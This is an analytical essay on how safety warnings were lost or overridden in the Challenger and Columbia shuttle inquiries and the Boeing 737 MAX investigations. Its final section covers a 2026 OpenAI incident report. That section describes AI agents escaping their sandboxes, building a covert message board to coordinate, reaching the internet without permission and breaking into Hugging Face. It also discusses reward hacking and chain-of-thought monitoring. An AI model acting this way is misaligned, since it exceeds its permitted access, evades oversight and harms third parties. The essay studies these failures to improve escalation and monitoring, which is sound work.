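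All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely, but that record gave little reason to prefer either estimate. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights would still happen 79% of the time. The formula used in the coding-model case gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of disaster per flight. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

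Feynman also showed how managers had turned a warning into reassurance. On one flight, erosion had gone a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In a test, an O-ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge where an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. Engineers would call that a failed design, since the beam was never supposed to crack.

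Some managers may have known the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and preferred their own of 1 in 100,000, so the gap does not prove that information was lost on its way up. Feynman could not tell whether the managers' figure was for internal or external use, and NASA defended it in one document by asserting that crewed flights were "necessarily" almost certain to succeed.

### Vaughan's explanation

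Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known explanation of why the managers behaved as they did. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan, a specialist in corporate misconduct, expected to find malpractice because of early press coverage. She concluded instead that people had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that doing so led to the disaster.

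Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept an anomaly as normal. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly in the history of the joint. Engineers found damage, officially acknowledged it as a risk, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and then NASA flew. Each safe flight became evidence for the next decision, and each new kind of damage extended the range of what people expected, though never by a large step. Thiokol's engineers took part as well, and the main chart that Boisjoly showed on the evening before the launch had originally set out the reasons for continuing to fly.

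The culture of production was the set of beliefs that made these steps seem reasonable. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a cheap and regular service, and people throughout the programme took for granted the need to balance safety against cost and schedule. Their engineering culture also expected arguments to be backed by numbers. On the evening of the teleconference, this put Boisjoly at a disadvantage, because he had only a mechanism, some photographs and a strong suspicion. Vaughan therefore saw the managers' demand for data as normal NASA practice, applied to a situation it suited badly.

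Structural secrecy explains why nobody outside the group corrected it. Vaughan divides structural secrecy into several parts, and the Commission's evidence contains examples of each.

The first is the pattern in which information arrived. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight might be followed by undamaged ones, as happened twice in late 1984. Others were weak. Thiokol attributed the damage of January 1985 partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which few people expected to recur the next year. By the end of 1985, damage had become so routine that it no longer attracted attention.

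Organisational structure and procedure accounted for the rest of the filtering. Specialists at Thiokol and Marshall understood the joint, while Aldrich and Moore oversaw thousands of parts and depended on what the specialists selected. This system reduced the 18 pages to one or two charts without anyone breaking a rule.

The last part of Vaughan's explanation is the place that the people who were supposed to check safety had in the organization. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had one employee who spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another who spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director in charge of developing the hardware. Nobody thought to invite any safety staff to the teleconference.

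The philosopher Robert Allinson objects to this explanation in *Saving Human Lives* (2005). He argues that people who had heard and understood a warning knowingly overrode it, and that attributing the result to culture and structure hides their responsibility. The testimony gives him considerable support. Boisjoly had written to Lund six months before the launch that a joint failure could mean "loss of human life". The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

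Allinson's account fits the managers on the call much better than it fits Aldrich and Moore, who never received the warning and so could not have overridden it. Even for the managers on the call, much depends on what "knowingly" means. They knew that the engineers objected, but Mulloy also cited tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. He may have believed that the engineers were wrong. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the danger. Those are different charges, and the documents don't settle which is right.

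The House Committee on Science and Technology, which conducted a second inquiry, placed less weight on communication. It saw the underlying problem as years of poor technical decisions by people at NASA and Thiokol who had enough information to act. If the committee was right, better reports to Level I might have prevented this launch, but the joint would still have needed a redesign that the people closest to it had put off.

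### Whether the data could have carried the warning

A warning can also fail because the evidence behind it is thin or poorly presented. During the teleconference, managers looked at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage. Seven of these flights had damage in the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The comparison left out the flights without damage. When the Rogers Commission added them, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

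A short calculation shows how strong this evidence was. One of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, which leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights out of n. Higher pressure in a leak test, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, might have caused the damage instead, since all four cold flights came after NASA had raised it. But among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, damage still occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the eleven warm ones, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

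The pattern is much less clear if the nozzle joints are included. The Commission's table shows some damage or heating on 10 of the 19 warm flights when both kinds of joint are counted, and the probability that the four coldest flights would all be in the damaged group by chance rises to 11%. To see the pattern, an engineer had to know that the field joint was the main concern and think to include the undamaged flights. The calculation also benefits from hindsight, because the dividing line at about 65°F comes from looking at the results.

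Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, carried out the analysis that nobody had done before the launch. They used data from the 23 flights to fit a logistic regression, a standard model for how a probability changes with some other quantity:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T

Here p is the chance that hot gas damages the first ring in any one field joint, and T is the temperature in °F. p is about 82% at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at Challenger's launch, and about 14% at 60°F. Most damage was harmless, so they also estimated how often it would lead to both rings failing. They put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

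Those two numbers would have given a reader a strong reason to wait for warmer weather. The first, for 31°F, is an extrapolation, since no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature, and the true risk could have been a good deal higher or lower. The second deserved more attention than it usually gets. Even on a mild day, the estimated risk from this joint alone was about one in 50, so a delay would have reduced the danger without removing it.

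In *Visual Explanations* (1997), the statistician and designer Edward Tufte blamed the engineers' charts. He argued that the engineers had the right conclusion and the necessary data, but had scattered the data over many pages, left out the undamaged flights and never plotted damage against temperature. Tufte drew such a plot, which showed the forecast temperature far below that of every earlier flight, and thought it would have stopped the launch.

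Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and had combined erosion and blow-by in one damage score, although the engineers feared blow-by in particular. They also said that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that Tufte plotted. The engineers had a few hours to prepare, and Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had been trying since October to get more data on the rubber's resilience.

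The reply is convincing as a defence of the engineers, who could not have drawn Tufte's chart that afternoon, but less so as a defence of NASA and Thiokol, which had flown with O-ring damage since 1981 and had a year after the cold flight of January 1985 to put the temperatures in one table. The Rogers Commission found that neither had done so. If they had, the warning would not have depended on a few people working under time pressure.

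Some of the best evidence could be understood without statistics. In 1985, Thiokol compressed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, much as a joint opens. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended. The joint had about 0.6 seconds to seal. Boisjoly mentioned these tests on the call, but as one point among many.

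Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also argued that the launch would fall outside the booster's qualified temperature range, which he understood to be 40 to 90°F. He testified that he could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold. He had this conversation with Mulloy and Reinartz while Thiokol's managers were conferring on their own, so the others on the call did not hear it.

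### Columbia and the debris slide

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day. During the 16-day flight, NASA formed a team of engineers from the agency and its contractors to assess the damage. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February because the foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing.

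Engineers at Boeing, one of the contractors, estimated the damage with Crater, a formula the company had developed from tests with small pieces of debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) reproduces one of the engineers' slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", along with an analysis by Tufte. "Conservatism" meant that the formula had predicted deeper damage than the tests produced, but a manager could easily take the title to mean that the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were safer than the calculation suggested.

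The slide's most important comparison was in the last line, in small type under several levels of bullet points. The piece of foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times the 3 cubic inches of the test pieces, so the reassuring result in the title had no clear bearing on it. The line above this comparison described the flight as "significantly outside" the test data. The word "significant" or "significantly" appeared five times on the slide, for everything from a small discrepancy in the formula to damage that could destroy the shuttle.

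The slide contained all the information needed to distrust its title. It is therefore a purer case of bad presentation than anything in the Challenger files, where the page for Level I left out the temperature. A better title would have been "Foam was 640 times larger than any test piece; damage unknown". Even a clearer version would have covered only part of the danger, because the slide was about tiles and the foam had struck a panel of another material on the wing's edge.

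On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to a manager, who summarised it aloud to the mission management team about an hour later. The team never studied the slides as a group. They heard that the foam might have caused some damage but that there was no threat to the flight. According to the Board, the team mostly discussed this conclusion and largely passed over the uncertainties behind it.

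The engineers had wanted pictures of the wing to reduce the guesswork. Military satellites or telescopes might have been able to take them, and the Board identified three separate requests, none of which went through the formal channel. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several people whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. She didn't reach the engineers who wanted them, found no requirement, and had the request to the Defense Department cancelled.

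The engineers learned that they had to show a mandatory need for the images, which meant showing that the damage was probably dangerous. They wanted the images to find out whether it was. The Board recognised the same reversed burden of proof as in 1986. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped to lead the assessment, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to the managers because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. NASA has since written formal rules for dissent.

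Pictures could have changed the decision only if NASA could do something about the damage, and several managers thought it could not. NASA later studied the options at the Board's request and concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if work had begun early enough. The belief that nothing could help may therefore have made people less curious about a very important finding.

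Columbia's history also resembled Challenger's. Foam had broken off the tank on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to see it mainly as a repair job between missions. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank had struck a booster, and the shuttle flew again before anyone had finished investigating. The Board described this in Vaughan's terms, as normalization of deviance and structural secrecy. This is not fully independent support for her theory, because she testified to the Board and then helped write its report.

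### Hindsight and the missing comparison

The investigators knew how the flights had ended when they wrote these reports. In experiments in the 1970s, Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. The head of reliability at Marshall told the Rogers Commission that, with the O-ring data assembled properly, the trend "just jumps off the page at you". It probably does for a reader who already knows which of the shuttle's many critical parts to look at. The Commission knew which subject to look for when it read several inches of paper from the readiness reviews, but Moore had to read such papers without knowing what was missing.

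Hindsight also affects testimony. The officials who said they would have stopped the launch were speaking a few weeks after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else. The Rogers Commission relied partly on such statements when it judged a launch "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. It may well be right, but there is some reason for doubt, because officials at headquarters were briefed at length on the damage in August 1985 and the flights continued.

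Inquiries seldom look at cases that ended well, but the Rogers Commission's appendix covers every flight. Level I heard nothing about the O-ring damage from the second, sixth and eleventh flights at the reviews that followed them. Before the 24th flight, it was incorrectly told that there had been no anomalies on the 23rd. All four flights approved at those reviews returned safely. The reporting before Challenger's launch was about as bad, but the weather was much colder.

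Because of those four safe flights, nobody can calculate from the two accidents how much a bad summary raises the chance of disaster, though the flights don't excuse the reports. To estimate the effect, NASA would have had to pick launches at random, whether or not they ended safely, and compare what the engineers knew with what top managers heard. It could have started in 1982, when the first item left out was a ring with 0.053 inches of erosion.

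## The Boeing 737 MAX investigations

The shuttle inquiries traced warnings within NASA and its contractors. Safety findings about the 737 MAX also had to pass from Boeing to its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the airliner in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard.

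The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight software, played a central part in both crashes. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. When a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

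*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest public record of who knew about the dangers. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

The report describes a finding that was lost the day before the Lion Air crash. On the aircraft's previous flight, the same faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, which saved the flight. After landing, the captain logged the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the log did not tell the next crew how the problem had been solved.

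### Employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives had permission to check whether designs met FAA rules. They were supposed to act for the FAA when making these checks, though Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the company.

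In principle, such a representative can pass an engineer's concerns to the regulator with few people in between. But in a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX programme had failed to act in the FAA's interests, though not all of these broke FAA rules.

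The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, was satisfied with the response to every "formally reported" case of undue pressure, according to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who fear the consequences of reporting pressure are unlikely to file a formal report.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Delegation may not be the underlying problem, since the report also noted that most regulators delegate, and that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

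### The ten-second test

On 1 November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.

Boeing's engineers repeated this result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018. The document gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds and said that a reaction time of more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. At least four authorized representatives knew of the result. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and Boeing replied that no rule had required it to. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he had not known about the result when he approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016.

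Boeing was relying on pilots to correct a false activation, so it needed to know how many would respond too late. It could not learn this from one slow response, or from the typical time of four seconds, however reassuring an engineer might have found it. Aviation regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If a bad sensor triggered MCAS once in a million hours, meeting that limit would require that no more than one crew in 1,000 respond too slowly. Boeing had already seen one slow response, and by the rule used in the coding-model case, it would have needed about 3,000 simulator sessions with none to show with 95% confidence that the rate was this low.

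### A stronger system and an old analysis

Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only at high speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a version that could activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

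Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed after it made MCAS stronger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that several certification documents still described the earlier, weaker version. Anyone at the FAA who relied on them would have assessed a system that Boeing no longer planned to build.

A few hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about it at the time, or whether Boeing had coordinated the two actions.

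Other people at the FAA did know about the wider operating range. Boeing told the committee that it had informed the agency of it "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had observed the new version in test flights. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the wider range but that Boeing had not pointed out the changes to the agency's certification engineers. These accounts can both be true, because a company can tell a regulator something without the information reaching the officials who need it. This is an example of Vaughan's structural secrecy across two organisations.

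Boeing's description of MCAS also made it easier to overlook. In 2013, a group of employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use its name internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System, an existing feature of the 737. An authorized representative agreed. The committee accepted that the description was technically accurate, and Boeing has pointed out that its staff repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new. Even so, none of the 88 "issue papers" the FAA and Boeing produced on particular features of the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

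Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid attention. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator for the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The product lead in the Crawford–Sobel model also had a reason to use a broad category that was true but hid an important difference.

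The FAA at first kept final approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

### Questions that received an answer

In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". Another representative asked about faulty sensor data in June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. A colleague replied that if the data were faulty, "MCAS shuts down immediately", but it did not do so in either crash.

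After the same flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Another replied that they didn't think so, except that pilots who struggled against MCAS might eventually end up "in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabiliser is far from the position needed for level flight. The second engineer described the danger fairly accurately but dismissed it.

These questions went no further than the colleagues who answered them. The representative who had raised concerns in June did not tell the FAA. Teal, who relied on the programme's engineers but did not manage them, told the committee he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

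The exchanges look worse in hindsight because engineers ask many such questions while developing an aircraft, and the committee already knew what had caused the crashes when it chose these from a huge number of documents. But the answer to the question about faulty data did not depend on a judgement of risk. Someone could have checked it by feeding false sensor readings to the software. A rule that keeps questions about a single point of failure open until someone has run a test would have caught the error.

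### The alert that did not work

Boeing had certified the MAX with a cockpit alert that should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the error.

Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017. It decided to delay the fix until 2020, when it planned to introduce a new version of the aircraft, and an authorized representative agreed. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The software supplier wrongly believed that Boeing had told its customers. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

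The delay is partly defensible because the FAA did not consider the alert necessary to meet its safety regulations. Nobody can be sure that a working alert would have prevented either crash, though it might have directed Lion Air's mechanics to the sensor. The silence is harder to defend because the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so it had to work on every aircraft, and pilots with the manual had reason to believe that no warning meant their sensors agreed.

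### Fifteen more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each issued instructions to pilots that did not mention MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after they asked about it.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The estimate went into a presentation for the FAA board that decides whether an aircraft is unsafe. The agency allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A year later, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

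The estimate was alarming, but it covered the fleet's whole lifetime, and officials had to decide whether to ground the aircraft for the next few months. If the fleet's lifetime were 30 years and the 15 crashes were equally likely at any time, there would be one every two years on average, and the chance of at least one in the three months between the analysis and the Ethiopian crash would be about 12%. If only a tenth as many aircraft were flying in those months as in an average year, the chance would fall to about 1%. Officials would also need to know how uncertain the estimate was, since analysts had little experience of how airline pilots responded to MCAS.

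According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its process for assessing risk, although there was room for improvement. If so, following the process more closely would not have grounded the MAX after the first crash.

### Lost, withheld or judged acceptable

Different failures stopped these findings, and some findings met more than one.

| Finding | How far it got | What went wrong |
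|---|---|---|
| Ten-second response | Boeing's technical documents and at least four authorized representatives | Lost on the way to the chief project engineer; withheld from the FAA, according to the House committee |
| Enlarged MCAS | FAA flight-test staff | Lost between FAA offices; withheld from the training evaluators, according to the Justice Department |
| Faulty data and repeated activation | The colleagues who answered | A factual error in one case, a risk judged acceptable in the other |
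| Broken alert | Boeing staff, including an authorized representative | Delay judged acceptable; fault withheld from the FAA and airlines, according to the committee |
| Estimate of 15 crashes | An FAA safety board | Continued flying judged acceptable during work on a fix |

The Justice Department's case concerned the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the wider range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. Boeing agreed to a settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if the company met certain conditions. Prosecutors also said that the misconduct had not been widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

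Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal weakens the explanation that one dishonest pilot kept the engineers' information from the FAA. It does not show that Boeing informed the training group properly, because Forkner could not have passed on a change he did not know about.

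In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement's terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the agreement. The department then made a new agreement with the company and asked the judge to dismiss the case, which happened in November 2025. Neither Boeing nor any individual was convicted over the MAX.

The House committee made a broader accusation than the prosecutors. The executive summary of its report lists a "culture of concealment" among the main themes. In the chapter on MCAS, the committee acknowledges a doubt that the summary leaves out, that it is difficult to know whether Boeing's omissions about MCAS were intentionally deceptive or a result of poor judgement.

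### How the investigations compare

The other investigations support much of the House report's account, although its language is harsher than theirs and, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found outdated documents, fragmented information and signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

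The two reports differ more on motive. The technical review mostly describes inadequate communication, while the House report describes concealment. This may be partly because they drew on different evidence. The technical reviewers spent two weeks on certification documents and received briefings from Boeing and the FAA, which had commissioned the review. Congressional staff also had internal emails and whistleblowers. Reviewers can see from a safety assessment that a fact is missing, but they need evidence like the minutes of the 2013 meeting to see why someone might have wanted to leave it out.

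The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House committee did not really dispute this, but argued that the rules were inadequate if two compliant aircraft could crash within five months. The rules did not require Boeing to hand over the ten-second result, so an auditor who checked only for the required documents would not have noticed that it was missing.

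### After the reforms

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. It also created a central safety organisation, and its board set up a safety committee. At the end of 2020, Congress passed a law that strengthened FAA oversight and required companies to disclose more information about safety-critical systems.

Early results were mixed. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. The tests measured pilots' reaction time to an MCAS failure, the same quantity as the 2012 result. The inspector general's 2021 audit found that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but two are still listed as open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to old aircraft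 designs.

The 2020 law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees. Boeing had safety policies and a system for reporting concerns, but some employees doubted that they could report openly without retaliation. Boeing had also reorganised the supervision of the employees who acted for the FAA. The panel thought this had made interference and retaliation less likely, but noted that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

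Senior managers could easily have missed this problem. They could see that the policies existed and count the reports, but the count would leave out any concerns that employees were afraid to report. The panel learned of this fear by interviewing staff, so its findings are better evidence of what people believed than of how often retaliation occurred.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, according to the agency, a company representative acting for the FAA found that a 737 MAX did not meet the required standards, and a Boeing employee pressed the representative to approve it anyway in time for its delivery date.

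## Incident reports published by AI developers

The closest thing to an accident inquiry at an AI company is usually a report the company writes about itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published a 38-page technical report. Most of it covers what the agents did, but it also records what some staff saw in the preceding weeks and how they responded.

### The warnings before the break-in

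In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands on a computer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and many had no permission to contact other agents or use the internet. But they could download software through a service inside OpenAI's network. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in this service asking for it. Other agents then began using the service to exchange messages, and by 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet.

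OpenAI's report describes these observations by staff:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in a hacking evaluation and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
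| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level break-in to the download service | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of an intrusion | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

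OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, seven weeks after one of OpenAI's teams saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The people who made contact apparently did not suspect those agents.

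According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the service failure on 5 July still did not know about the board, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI does not say who these responders were, whether any of them worked on the July failure, or whom the team in May had told.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post summarising the report, came out on the same day. It covers the team's observation in May and the incident that staff opened on 5 July, but neither its text nor its timeline of 16 events mentions 27 June. The table of key events at the end of the full report also omits that date, although it includes what responders did on 5 July. Someone who read only the post would not learn that staff had found the message board two weeks before the break-in and advised that the run could continue. The full report describes this, so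 OpenAI was not hiding it, but an executive deciding how to change the company's procedures would need to know about it.

OpenAI's short post is franker about responsibility than the technical report. The report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI writes in the post that they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

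### Why nobody stopped the runs

Part of OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit neatly into the usual types of safety or security incident. For example, a message board that agents build for themselves is a security problem because it can help them get out of their sandboxes. It is also an alignment problem because the models are not pursuing their tasks in the way their developers intended.

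The response on 5 and 6 July is consistent with a team that saw the incident mainly as a security problem. Staff removed exposed credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and told the software's maker about the flaw, as they might have done after an attack by a human outsider. Blocking the known routes did not address the models' tendency to look for others, and OpenAI was about to give the same kind of task to the same family of models. Some of the agents it launched had learned from training during the weeks when the first board existed.

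Categories explain less about 27 June. By then the responders had looked beyond the security alert and found that agents in an evaluation were using a message board. They seem to have settled the matter locally, as Lawrence Mulloy did with the O-ring dispute. On-call staff have to decide whether an alert needs immediate action, and "the run can continue" may be a reasonable answer to that question, but it doesn't address whether the people who train the models should hear about the board. OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice. It also doesn't say whether the responders told anyone more senior, but if they did, the responsible leaders still hadn't heard eight days later.

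A fixed escalation trigger might have taken this choice away from the on-call staff. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents, and is now adding triggers for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents. This suggests that the old plan had no such trigger, or only a vague one. The change is fairly weak evidence about the cause, though, because companies tend to adopt many remedies after an incident, including some for problems that played no part in it. A trigger also works only if someone recognises that it applies. The team in May saw one agent using the board and might not have called that coordination. A rule about forbidden internet access would have been easier to write, since an agent either has permission or doesn't.

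There is also some evidence for normalization of deviance. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, is common and affects all current frontier models. Staff who often see agents cheat may treat a new trick as just another case to patch. The evaluation, ExploitGym, also asks agents to attack software, so an agent that scans a network can appear to be doing its assigned task.

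But at NASA this process took years and left a series of written justifications. OpenAI's report describes three observations in six weeks, possibly by three different groups, and gives no sign that anyone used an earlier decision to justify a later one. Staff also did not treat the compromise of 5 July as normal. Local closure and structural secrecy seem to me better explanations, although an internal email from June could change that.

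Several reasonable decisions by separate teams can add up to a bad one. Suppose there is initially a 2% chance that the agents are heading for a serious breach, and that each of three warning signs is five times as likely to appear if they are as if they are not. A team that sees only one sign should raise its estimate to about 9%. If stopping the runs is justified only when the chance exceeds 10%, each team can reasonably carry on. Someone who saw all three signs would multiply the odds of 2 to 98 by 125 and get a probability of about 72%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the signs as independent. It also understates the case against resuming on 7 July, because an administrator-level break-in is far stronger evidence than the warning signs in this example.

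### An earlier alarm

OpenAI has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. These monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI also writes that it used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour for its retrospective reviews. It does not say whether the deployed monitors had the same improvements. If they did, OpenAI tested them on the same incident it had used to improve them, and the result doesn't show how they would do on the next one.

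OpenAI also doesn't give a false alarm rate. METR found that the July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 harmless runs each had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, staff would receive about 20 false pages. An on-call engineer who had already dealt with 19 false pages might not respond to the next page as OpenAI's reconstruction assumes.

The larger problem is that staff had already investigated two earlier alerts, one 14 days before the breach and the other six days before. A third would have helped only if the person who responded to it had acted differently. This is presumably why OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

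### The scope of METR's investigation

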